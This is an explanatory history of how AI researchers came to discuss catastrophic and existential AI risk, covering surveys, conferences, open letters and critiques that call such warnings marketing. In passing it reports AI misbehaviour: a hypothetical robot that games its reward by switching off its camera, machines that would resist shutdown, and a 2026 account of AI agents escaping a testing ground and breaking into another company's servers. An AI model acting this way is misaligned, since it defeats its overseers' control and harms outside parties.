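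Müller and Bostrom let respondents comment with or without their names, and PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* shows no clear difference in tone between the signed and anonymous comments. Stuart Russell signed a comment saying that the field needed to take itself seriously and that "it is time to grow up". Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, signed one calling recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning". The roboticist Wolfram Burgard signed one saying he had no fears. One anonymous respondent asked what would become of humankind if the technology fell into the wrong hands, but another had no interest in the questions and no opinion about them. The anonymous fellow whom Etzioni quoted insulted Bostrom and expressed no worry.

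Researchers' estimates of the risk are weak evidence, at best, that fear kept them from speaking openly. Alexander Kruel asked academics how likely human extinction was, assuming a badly made machine. Most of those who let him publish their names with a figure put it at about 1% or less. In the confidential survey of 2016, the median was 5%. People being more candid in private would explain the gap, but the two groups were different, and respondents to the survey may have put a few percent on each of its five outcomes simply because they were listed.

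There was a larger gap between what researchers said was valuable and what they did. In 2016, 8% of respondents thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than others. If the respondents were typical, that would come to about 137 of the 1,634 authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted. Yet the major machine-learning conferences published at most a couple of dozen safety papers in 2019. Fear of looking foolish could explain some of this gap, but so could a lack of grants or supervisors, or not knowing where to begin. People also often work on things they don't consider the most valuable.

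The timing of changes in researchers' views suggests that they did think the danger was remote. The subject became easier to discuss between 2016 and 2019, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a follow-up in which people who had answered in 2016 moved the date by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance from 2062 to 2076. If they had been hiding an expectation that it would come soon, that date should have moved earlier. Bengio stayed calm after reading a draft of Russell's book and became alarmed only after he saw what ChatGPT could do.

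Researchers who took their confidence from one another don't quite fit either column of the table. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger writes that before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". By his account, several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. A newcomer who made the same assumption and never checked it would have sincerely doubted the danger, and would have given the next newcomer another reason to doubt it.

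## What made the subject respectable between 2012 and 2017?

Catastrophic AI risk became a respectable subject mainly because AI had started to work, especially for recognising images and speech. Prominent people drew attention to the risk, and donors then paid for research on it. In January 2017 the heads of several leading laboratories attended a conference that endorsed planning for "catastrophic or existential risks". But most researchers had accepted a narrower subject, how to stop AI systems from doing things nobody intended, which they could study without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

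### From AlexNet to *Superintelligence*

The order of events rules out some explanations, because an event can't have caused a change of mind that came before it.

| Date | Event | Main participants |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton |
| 9 August 2013 | Panel at IJCAI in Beijing | Stuart Russell (chair), Joanna Bryson, Henry Kautz, Anders Sandberg, Sebastian Thrun |
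| April 2014 | Article on the risks of advanced AI | Stephen Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek |
| July 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom |
| 2–5 January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | Future of Life Institute; AI researchers from universities and companies |
| 11 January 2015 | News of the open letter | Over 70 first signatories, later more than 8,000 |
| 15 January 2015 | Gift of $10 million for research | Elon Musk |
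| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley |
| 5–8 January 2017 | Asilomar conference | Future of Life Institute; most of the field's best-known leaders |

In the ImageNet contest, programs had to name what was in a photograph. The right answer was missing from the five guesses made by AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Many researchers who had given up on neural networks years earlier returned to them because of this result.

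Russell put his question about success to the field the following summer. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, announced that its researcher Anders Sandberg would join a panel in Beijing called "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?" In *The Future of AI*, his slides for the panel, Russell told his colleagues that progress was accelerating and that they might soon have a roadmap. He said success would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last event ...".

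Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalled that several panellists had worried that nobody would come on a Friday afternoon, when delegates could go and see the city. The hall was full, fuller than for many of the plenary lectures. The panel argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One of the optimists said that such disasters had destroyed only some groups of people, and Bryson answered, "Groups are getting bigger." When someone in the audience asked what the panel recommended, Russell apparently wanted AI researchers to organise as the scientists who opposed biological weapons had, and to do better than the physicists. Thrun, who had been on the AAAI panel, was extremely optimistic.

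Hundreds of AI researchers evidently wanted to hear about the subject before Hawking, Musk or Bostrom's book had made it famous, though the people who filled the hall didn't necessarily agree with the speaker.

The following spring, Russell and three physicists, including Hawking, wrote *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) for the general public. The article took its title from a Hollywood film. Its best-known lines, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, came almost directly from Russell's Beijing slides. Newspapers associated the article with Hawking, but Russell had already presented the argument to his fellow AI researchers.

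In the version that ran in The Independent on 1 May, the four imagined an alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and people replying, "OK, call us when you get here". They thought the world was treating AI much the same way. They wrote that little serious research was happening outside four non-profit institutes, all set up to study the future or its dangers.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the subject from an academic publisher, came out in July 2014. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it in the journal *Futures*. David Krueger remembers that AI researchers widely criticised the book and often dismissed it as "philosophy", but he also thinks it started the conversation.

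### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. It kept journalists out and forbade anyone to repeat another person's remarks without permission. These rules made it easier to speculate aloud than in 2009, when reporters covered the AAAI panel's findings under headlines about machines outsmarting people.

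The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists among the organisers both chairs of the AAAI panel, both writers of the standard textbook, the president of IJCAI and all three founders of DeepMind. In the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on a panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg. The AAAI panel had included nobody like Vinge or Yudkowsky, so mainstream researchers were now discussing the idea with people they had once kept at a distance.

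Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, are missing from the group photograph, as is Andrew Ng. Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet, is in it.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did sign the open letter that came out of the meeting. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced it on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Oren Etzioni and his 1994 co-author Daniel Weld also signed, although Etzioni was publicly arguing against fear of AI. Many AAAI fellows had signed by the time AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter. According to Ju (2015), Bart Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes helped write it.

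### Selman's explanation

Selman's slides for the Future of Life Institute are the best evidence of why opinion changed. He had co-chaired the AAAI panel, whose members saw no great urgency, and he described the change to people who could have contradicted him. The slides are undated, but they share a title with the Puerto Rico session on the intelligence explosion, and the programme lists him as speaking there on 4 January 2015. He therefore spoke a week before CSER announced the letter and eleven days before Musk's gift, so neither can have caused the change he described.

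Selman reported a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" in the five years since the panel. He attributed it to a series of events, the main one being that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years.

Perception mattered so much because programs for planning, reasoning and making decisions relied on being given a description of their surroundings, but robots couldn't really see or hear. Selman gave the example of Stanley, Thrun's self-driving car of 2005, which Selman said drove around "blind". Once a machine could turn camera images into a description of a room, researchers could connect it to decades of existing work on deciding what to do next. Selman expected that combination to be a "game changer".

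Selman also pointed out that the field hadn't expected this. The main ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed computers several orders of magnitude more powerful and much more data. Many researchers had moved on to other methods. He saw this as support for Hans Moravec's "hardware hypothesis". If experts had misjudged a method they already had, their confidence that human-level AI was remote deserved less weight.

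He did not predict that it would arrive soon. Machines still lacked common sense, and he used a sentence of Etzioni's as a test: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" means the table. (Language models have since learned to answer such questions easily.) He also saw no consensus on what researchers should do, even among those who now thought human-level AI was approaching.

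Selman gave no figures, and "a good fraction" could mean a tenth of the field or half of it. He spoke at a conference he had helped organise, where people who had changed their minds were probably over-represented. But others independently gave the same reason. Krueger became alarmed in late 2012 when he took Hinton's course on neural networks. Dario Amodei, who went from Baidu to Google and then OpenAI, said he became interested in safety as he watched neural networks improve quickly but still fail unpredictably.

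Selman's account also fits the AAAI panel's 2009 report, in which the chairs gave slow progress as a reason for the lack of urgency. When progress sped up, one of them became more concerned, which is consistent with that reasoning.

### Musk's $10 million

CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that Musk, one of its advisers, would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. By his own account, researchers' endorsement of AI safety came before his gift. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them.

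The institute planned to spend about $6 million of it in the first round. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy thought too many good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000, which brought the number of projects to 37 and the average grant to a little under $200,000. Open Philanthropy described the round as the first set of grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on the subject.

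The money went to a wide range of people. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received one for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), £1 million went to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. Selman and Thomas Dietterich, who had both been on the AAAI panel, also received grants.

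Open Philanthropy found that deep learning, the field whose success had prompted the new interest in AI risk, was somewhat under-represented in the round. The organisers had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the grants were too small to justify the long application forms; researchers who could get money from Google or Facebook didn't need to apply.

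### How to sign without mentioning extinction

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is only a few paragraphs long and does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Its signatories called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and declared that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hardly any engineer could disagree with that, so Bengio could sign the letter without contradicting himself, even though he told Canadian radio listeners around this time that the danger was overblown.

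The letter referred readers to a longer document with the same title, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published under their own names. (Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.) The document goes much further than the letter. In it, they wrote that a machine choosing the best actions for its task would "rationally avoid" attempts to deactivate or repurpose it, which is step 4 of Russell's argument. They also asked for research on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist correction.

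Russell and colleagues still introduced the subject carefully. Their research agenda begins with jobs, law and self-driving cars. Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion get their own paragraph only at the end, mostly as quotations from the AAAI panel and AI100. To justify working on long-term risks, they asked readers to accept only that the chance of building human-level AI was "non-negligible". They compared such work to insuring a house, which makes sense even if it probably won't burn down. To warn against confidently ruling out human-level AI, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

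The letter's 8,000 signatures show that the subject had become safe to endorse, but not how many signers were worried about human extinction. The letter also leaves open how much time there might be and whether anyone should slow down if the research fails.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, went further in the same direction. They wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of real AI systems. They illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

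- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns rewards for seeing no mess switches off its own camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It can't ask someone about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn the difference between a sweet wrapper and a phone from a few answers.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
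- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments on each problem. For side effects, one simple idea is to reduce the robot's reward by d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the world's current state and its starting state. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner, this penalty wouldn't require a list of everything worth protecting. But the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing anything, so they considered comparing the results of its actions with what would happen if it did nothing. Doing nothing can also cause damage, though, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops. A doctoral student could spend years on this problem without having any opinion about superintelligence.

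In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided basing their case on "extreme scenarios". They argued that researchers didn't need such scenarios to discuss accidents, and that invoking them could lead to speculation that lacked precision. They listed the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". Yet they thanked several people who worried about those scenarios, including Krueger, and a Future of Life Institute grant had supported their coauthor Paul Christiano. This resembles what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary work, in that they took up some of the futurists' questions, and accepted some of their donors' money, while distinguishing their own work as science.

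Amodei seems to have meant the distinction sincerely. In a podcast that August (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), he said he didn't rule out extreme scenarios and was glad someone was thinking about them. He preferred problems he could test, because science progresses by trial and error. But he also said that these same problems, in a system more powerful than people, would lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom described. The paper contains no statement as plain as this. The closest is a remark in its conclusion that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge". The possibility that a machine might stop people from switching it off, which is central to Russell's argument, appears briefly in the paper as an "interesting problem in its own right".

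The approach won over people Bostrom had not. Chris Olah, who led the paper with Amodei, wrote on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review described Google as looking for a "middle way". Amodei was pleased that even Etzioni had praised the paper, calling its writers "the right people asking the right questions". He thought Etzioni and others had mostly objected to the subject's vagueness, since nobody had told them how to work on it.

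### Existential risk in print at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held its second large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AAAI panel in 2009. Ng, LeCun and Bengio, who were missing from the Puerto Rico photograph, attended, although Hinton apparently did not. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) also lists Etzioni, Musk, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the Google co-founder Larry Page as attendees. David Chalmers, who had complained in 2010 that academics ignored the singularity, was on the superintelligence panel.

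The organisers compiled a list of principles from earlier reports, revised it after surveying the participants, and had small groups argue over the wording. They then surveyed everyone again. At least 90% of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

This time the text mentioned the dangers. Principle 21, reproduced in a legislative resolution on LegiScan, calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" that is "commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. Four months earlier, the AI100 panel had said superhuman robots were probably impossible.

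Sceptics could still agree to both. Anyone who thought the expected impact was close to zero could support principle 21 and conclude that very little planning was needed. Weld signed the principles but said that principle 19 bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might come very soon. He called this a distraction from nearer problems and said he was much more worried about job losses than about Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

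### Progress, arguments, eminence or money?

Technical progress best explains the timing. In 2000 Bill Joy, an eminent computer scientist, warned of extinction in a widely read magazine. He had the arguments of Moravec, Kurzweil and others to draw on, but AI researchers did not take up the subject. The main difference in 2014 was that AI had begun to do things they had not expected so soon.

But progress alone can't explain the change, because some of the people closest to it were the least worried. Krueger recalls that journalists asked Hinton, Bengio and LeCun about the danger, and that all three played it down. He thinks they had been underdogs for so long that they didn't want to hear that their success might be bad news. He is guessing at their motives, and they may have known better than anyone how limited their systems still were. Besides seeing the machines improve, people needed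 a reason to think that a more capable machine might be harder to control.

Russell and Bostrom supplied that reason, but most of it wasn't new. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark credit the idea that a machine would resist interruption to a talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro at the 2007 Singularity Summit and to a 2012 journal article by Bostrom. The central argument had therefore been available for years to anyone willing to look among the futurists. Better arguments explain why the new research was about objectives and control rather than robots that come to hate people, but they don't explain why researchers started listening when they did.

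Endorsements made the subject easier to raise, but their influence depended on the audience. Hawking and Musk could get the attention of newspapers and governments, but neither was an AI researcher. Russell was, and had co-written the field's main textbook. Yet Krueger remembers deep-learning researchers dismissing him as a "GOFAI" man, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-written logic and rules that came before machine learning. This was unfair, since Russell had published on machine learning, including a paper with Andrew Ng in 2000 on how a machine could infer people's goals from their behaviour. Technical progress such as AlexNet made his warning more plausible, but it also reduced his authority by raising the standing of people who thought his kind of expertise was out of date.

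The open letter helped with this problem because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed it. A student could now tell a sceptical supervisor that the leaders of deep learning supported research on safety, even if they had endorsed much weaker claims than Russell's. The signatures were partly a result of the change as well as a cause, since people like Selman were already more concerned when they signed.

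Large-scale funding came too late to have started the change, but it can explain why there were more papers and workshops after 2015, including some of the work behind "Concrete Problems". Much smaller sums may have mattered more before that. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of CSER, paid for the Puerto Rico conference. Without it, there might have been no letter for Musk to agree with. The Beijing panel cost even less, and a mainstream journal, *Artificial Intelligence*, paid for it.

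### "That's cool"

In 2016, Krueger thought the subject was gaining acceptance. "Concrete Problems" had come out, and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. People mostly stopped mocking him. By Krueger's account, Bengio had once called the worry nonsense but now called it valid, and thought it was probably good for a few people to work on it, though he saw more pressing problems.

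His conversations at conferences puzzled him, though. When strangers asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say "That's cool" and mention their own speciality, such as computer vision. When he asked whether they worried that AI might kill everyone, they would say not really and go back to their own research. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and politely changing the subject.

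This is a composite of several conversations that Krueger wrote down a decade later, but other people noticed something similar at the time. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. She heard researchers insist that the discussion should cover only short-term issues, then describe their own work on control and transparency, which also matters for the long term. Seth Baum, who directs a research institute on global catastrophes, told Amodei in the August podcast that open opposition might be less of an obstacle than people who "just essentially ignore it". When he raised social questions as an engineer, his colleagues told him that it was nice and he should get back to work.

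Amodei had met such people and didn't much mind. He said that research depends on specialisation, and that someone who only wants to build a better speech recogniser can leave safety to others if enough others work on it. He thought too few people had been working on safety a year earlier, but that the number was growing.

Leaving a problem to its specialists is reasonable in most of science. It works less well for extinction, because the computer-vision researcher would die too and might be helping to bring the danger closer. But this attitude suggests that the strangers weren't observing a taboo. Krueger had raised the subject himself and would have welcomed their interest, so they had no need to hide it. They seem to have accepted AI safety as a legitimate speciality and assumed that, as with any other speciality, other people would work on it.

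## What did capable language models change, and what reluctance remains?

Language models that could converse and reason persuaded some of the field's most eminent researchers that human-level AI might be years away. In 2023 hundreds of people working in AI signed a statement that named human extinction as a risk, and in 2026 senior employees of leading AI companies said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Researchers who raise the subject now have less reason to fear looking foolish, but they are more likely to be accused of marketing or to get into trouble with an employer.

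### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Bengio recalls immediately looking for its failures and finding some, but becoming more and more impressed within a month or two. He thought the best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected. In GPT-4, the next model, he also saw progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had been trying to give neural networks for almost a decade.

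The design had apparently changed very little. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably just used more computing power and trained the model for longer, or on better data. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked something needed for deliberate reasoning, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply it. He had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries. Because that gap might now be closing, he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

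The new forecast weakened most of his reasons for staying calm. Machines no longer looked incompetent, and human-level AI might not be an unknown kind of machine that nobody could plan for. He also accepted Hinton's argument that human-level AI would soon become superhuman, because computers can share what they have learned far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

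He gave a more personal account in a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations, but didn't take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He also said it is "very hard for academics to digest something like this". This fits his earlier account, since the arguments were much the same as those he had read in Russell's draft, but he now thought the danger could come within the lifetime of people he loved.

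Hinton also shortened his forecast. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but "Obviously, I no longer think that." In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He said the company had acted very responsibly and denied that he had left to criticise it.

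Nothing suggests that Google tried to silence Hinton. But he preferred to resign before speaking at length, even though he was about as secure as a scientist can be. Younger employees, who needed their salaries, had more reason to be careful.

Both men had signed the open letter of 2015, which didn't mention extinction. They were now willing to use the word.

### Twenty-two words

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble says that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously.

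A researcher who is worried but thinks nobody else is may say nothing, which gives other worried researchers the same impression. A public list of names can break this cycle without changing anyone's opinion, by making the worry common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows about it and knows that everybody else does.

Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including top executives from three of the leading AI companies, signed a statement warning of this risk. Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did Ray Kurzweil, whom mainstream researchers had once been embarrassed to be associated with.

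An AI professor objected in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that a sentence worded this way was bound to create alarm and that its authors should explain how extinction could happen. The complaint is fair, since people know roughly how a pandemic or a nuclear war kills but not how AI might. But a longer text would probably have lost the support of people who agreed about the danger but disagreed about how it would come about.

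David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that he had started the statement. He also said that for most of his time in the field, extinction risk was "considered a taboo topic" and researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026).

Krueger seems to be the only AI researcher to have said so plainly on an official record that a taboo existed. But he named nobody whose career had suffered, and just before he mentioned the taboo he said that when he reached Montreal "nobody was really thinking about it", which describes neglect rather than fear. His testimony makes more sense as an account of two periods, one in 2013, when few people had considered the question, and one after 2014, when those who raised it were mocked.

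Politicians took notice quickly. In an April 2023 article, Krueger described how the White House press secretary could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth might die because of AI. By June, the Center for AI Safety had noted that the same administration's research plan called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence".

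### Five percent or three percent?

AI Impacts ran its third survey of AI researchers in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 people invited replied, or about 14%. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5% or more.

The median was also 5% in 2016, when the survey asked about an extremely bad outcome "such as human extinction". The wording and sample differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ChatGPT changed the typical researcher's estimate of the danger much less than it changed Bengio's or Hinton's.

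Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had been on the 2008–2009 panel, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He wanted funding for careful research on each risk and benefit, and doubted that most respondents had done any such analysis.

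The objection about assumptions is sound, but it doesn't make the risk negligible. Someone who puts the risk at 5% if the machine exists, and thinks there is an even chance that anyone will build it, puts the overall risk at 2.5%.

Refusals like Dietterich's can also bias a survey, because people who find the questions alarmist drop out. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation for a different reason. She said she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the replies came disproportionately from junior people. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, where researchers would probably have given more weight to present harms.

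Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and called such vague notions "a smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems. Some critics distrusted the survey because AI Impacts had received money from effective altruists, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Katja Grace, who co-led the work, replied that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

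A team at University College London (UCL) got very different results by asking a different question. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the team's survey of over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries. The researchers answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by topic.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in journals | 3,718 coded answers from researchers in universities, industry and government |
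| Question | How likely is extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | "What worries you most about AI?" |
| Result | Half said 5% or more | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |

Researchers in the UCL survey mentioned malicious use most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). More of them mentioned hype (5.1%) than extinction.

The two results are compatible. A person can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. AI Impacts asked every respondent to estimate the chance of extinction. UCL's test was much stricter because respondents had to think of extinction themselves and rank it above everything else.

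The share of answers about existential risk also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding both to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall under several categories. That total would be close to the share for misinformation. But the team also divided up worries about how people use AI, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, most researchers were thinking about what people do with AI.

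Given the UCL result, many of the researchers who still rarely mention extinction may be focused on other issues rather than reluctant to discuss it. However, both surveys came before the events of 2026, and neither included a question about whether people felt free to speak.

### AAAI reports again

In March 2025, AAAI published another presidential report, on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi, the outgoing president, led the report, which covered 17 topics (Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*). The 2008–2009 panel had devoted a subgroup to loss of control.

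*AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter by a group that Brooks chaired, came closest to the old panel's concerns about public opinion. The group wanted to correct people who expected too much of AI, whereas the panel had wanted to calm people who were afraid of it. The chapter asked how experienced researchers could remain "honest brokers" when people quite new to the field were making claims out of line with reality. Its history of the subject focused on hype, which it blamed for the AI winters.

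The chapter mentions loss of control only as a growing public worry, citing a 2017 study that Eric Horvitz co-wrote. Horvitz and Selman had described the worry in much the same way in 2009. Brooks's group was writing about exaggeration and didn't have to assess the danger, but a reader of either document would learn more about people's fears than about whether they were justified.

AAAI also surveyed its community this time. Of those who answered the questions on this theme, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Brooks's group took this to mean that people overrate AI. Respondents who thought the public underrated AI would also have disagreed, but 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research, which supports the group's reading. Only about a third of all respondents chose to answer this part of the survey, and the group warned that this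 could bias the results.

The group also asked how researchers could rejoin the conversation "if we are currently left out". In 2009 a reporter could go to AAAI for the field's opinion, but by 2025 companies and their founders were making most of the public statements. Two members of the old panel, Dietterich and Peter Stone, later discussed the chapter on video with Brooks and the psychologist Gary Marcus.

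Brooks's group cited a November 2024 estimate that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. That looked right for a while. GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and two White House advisers quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* seized on the disappointment. David Sacks said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Russell answered that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Within a year, AI had made what Axios called "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research.

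### Is the warning an advertisement?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, clearly states the case against talk of extinction in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). The piece starts with the American cigarette companies, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Other industries copied them.

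AI companies, he argues, do something new. They tell politicians that their products might one day wipe out civilisation, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms look small. It also makes the companies seem like the only people able to control what they have built. He offers several pieces of evidence:

- Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it.
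- The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and the companies saw such laws as a threat to their profits.
- Official documents on AI risk, from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021, had not listed the collapse of society among the dangers.
- In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the sentence about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months afterwards she pushed for weakening much of the AI Act.

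The last point is the most telling, because politicians have limited time and voluntary promises about a distant catastrophe restrict companies less than binding rules about discrimination. Kayser-Bril says executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it in a secret meeting.

His account works less well for people who weren't executives. He attributes the statement of May 2023 to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were among hundreds of signatories, and Krueger, an academic, had initiated it. The Center for AI Safety, which published it, was not trying to avoid rules on present harms. The week after the statement appeared, the Center backed several proposals from AI ethics researchers and cited with approval an argument for making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Hinton gave up a job at Google to issue his warnings. The order of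 von der Leyen's remarks also doesn't show that the first caused the others.

Roman Yampolskiy had used the tobacco companies to make the opposite point, that people whose income depends on AI will find it hard to admit it is dangerous. Both mechanisms could operate at once, since a company may gain from announcing a vague future danger even if admitting a specific present one would hurt it.

Other writers see the warnings as a sales tactic. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calling extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Anthropic gave such critics material in July 2026 with a commercial about asking the "hard questions", which Landymore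 (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, read as a hint that the product could be lethal.

A warning about AI can be sincere, or true, even if it also helps to sell AI. But the charge that such warnings are marketing puts researchers in an awkward position. Someone who talks about extinction in 2026 may sound like a salesman, and an academic with no shares in an AI company can resent that as much as sounding like a science-fiction fan in 2005.

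### "We really do earnestly believe"

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task. Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people eventually signed. It described "a real risk" that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down.

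*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A subject is hard to call taboo when over a thousand people inside the industry discuss it under their own names. But they were asking governments to act, and explained that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which let them express alarm without accusing their own employers of anything in particular.

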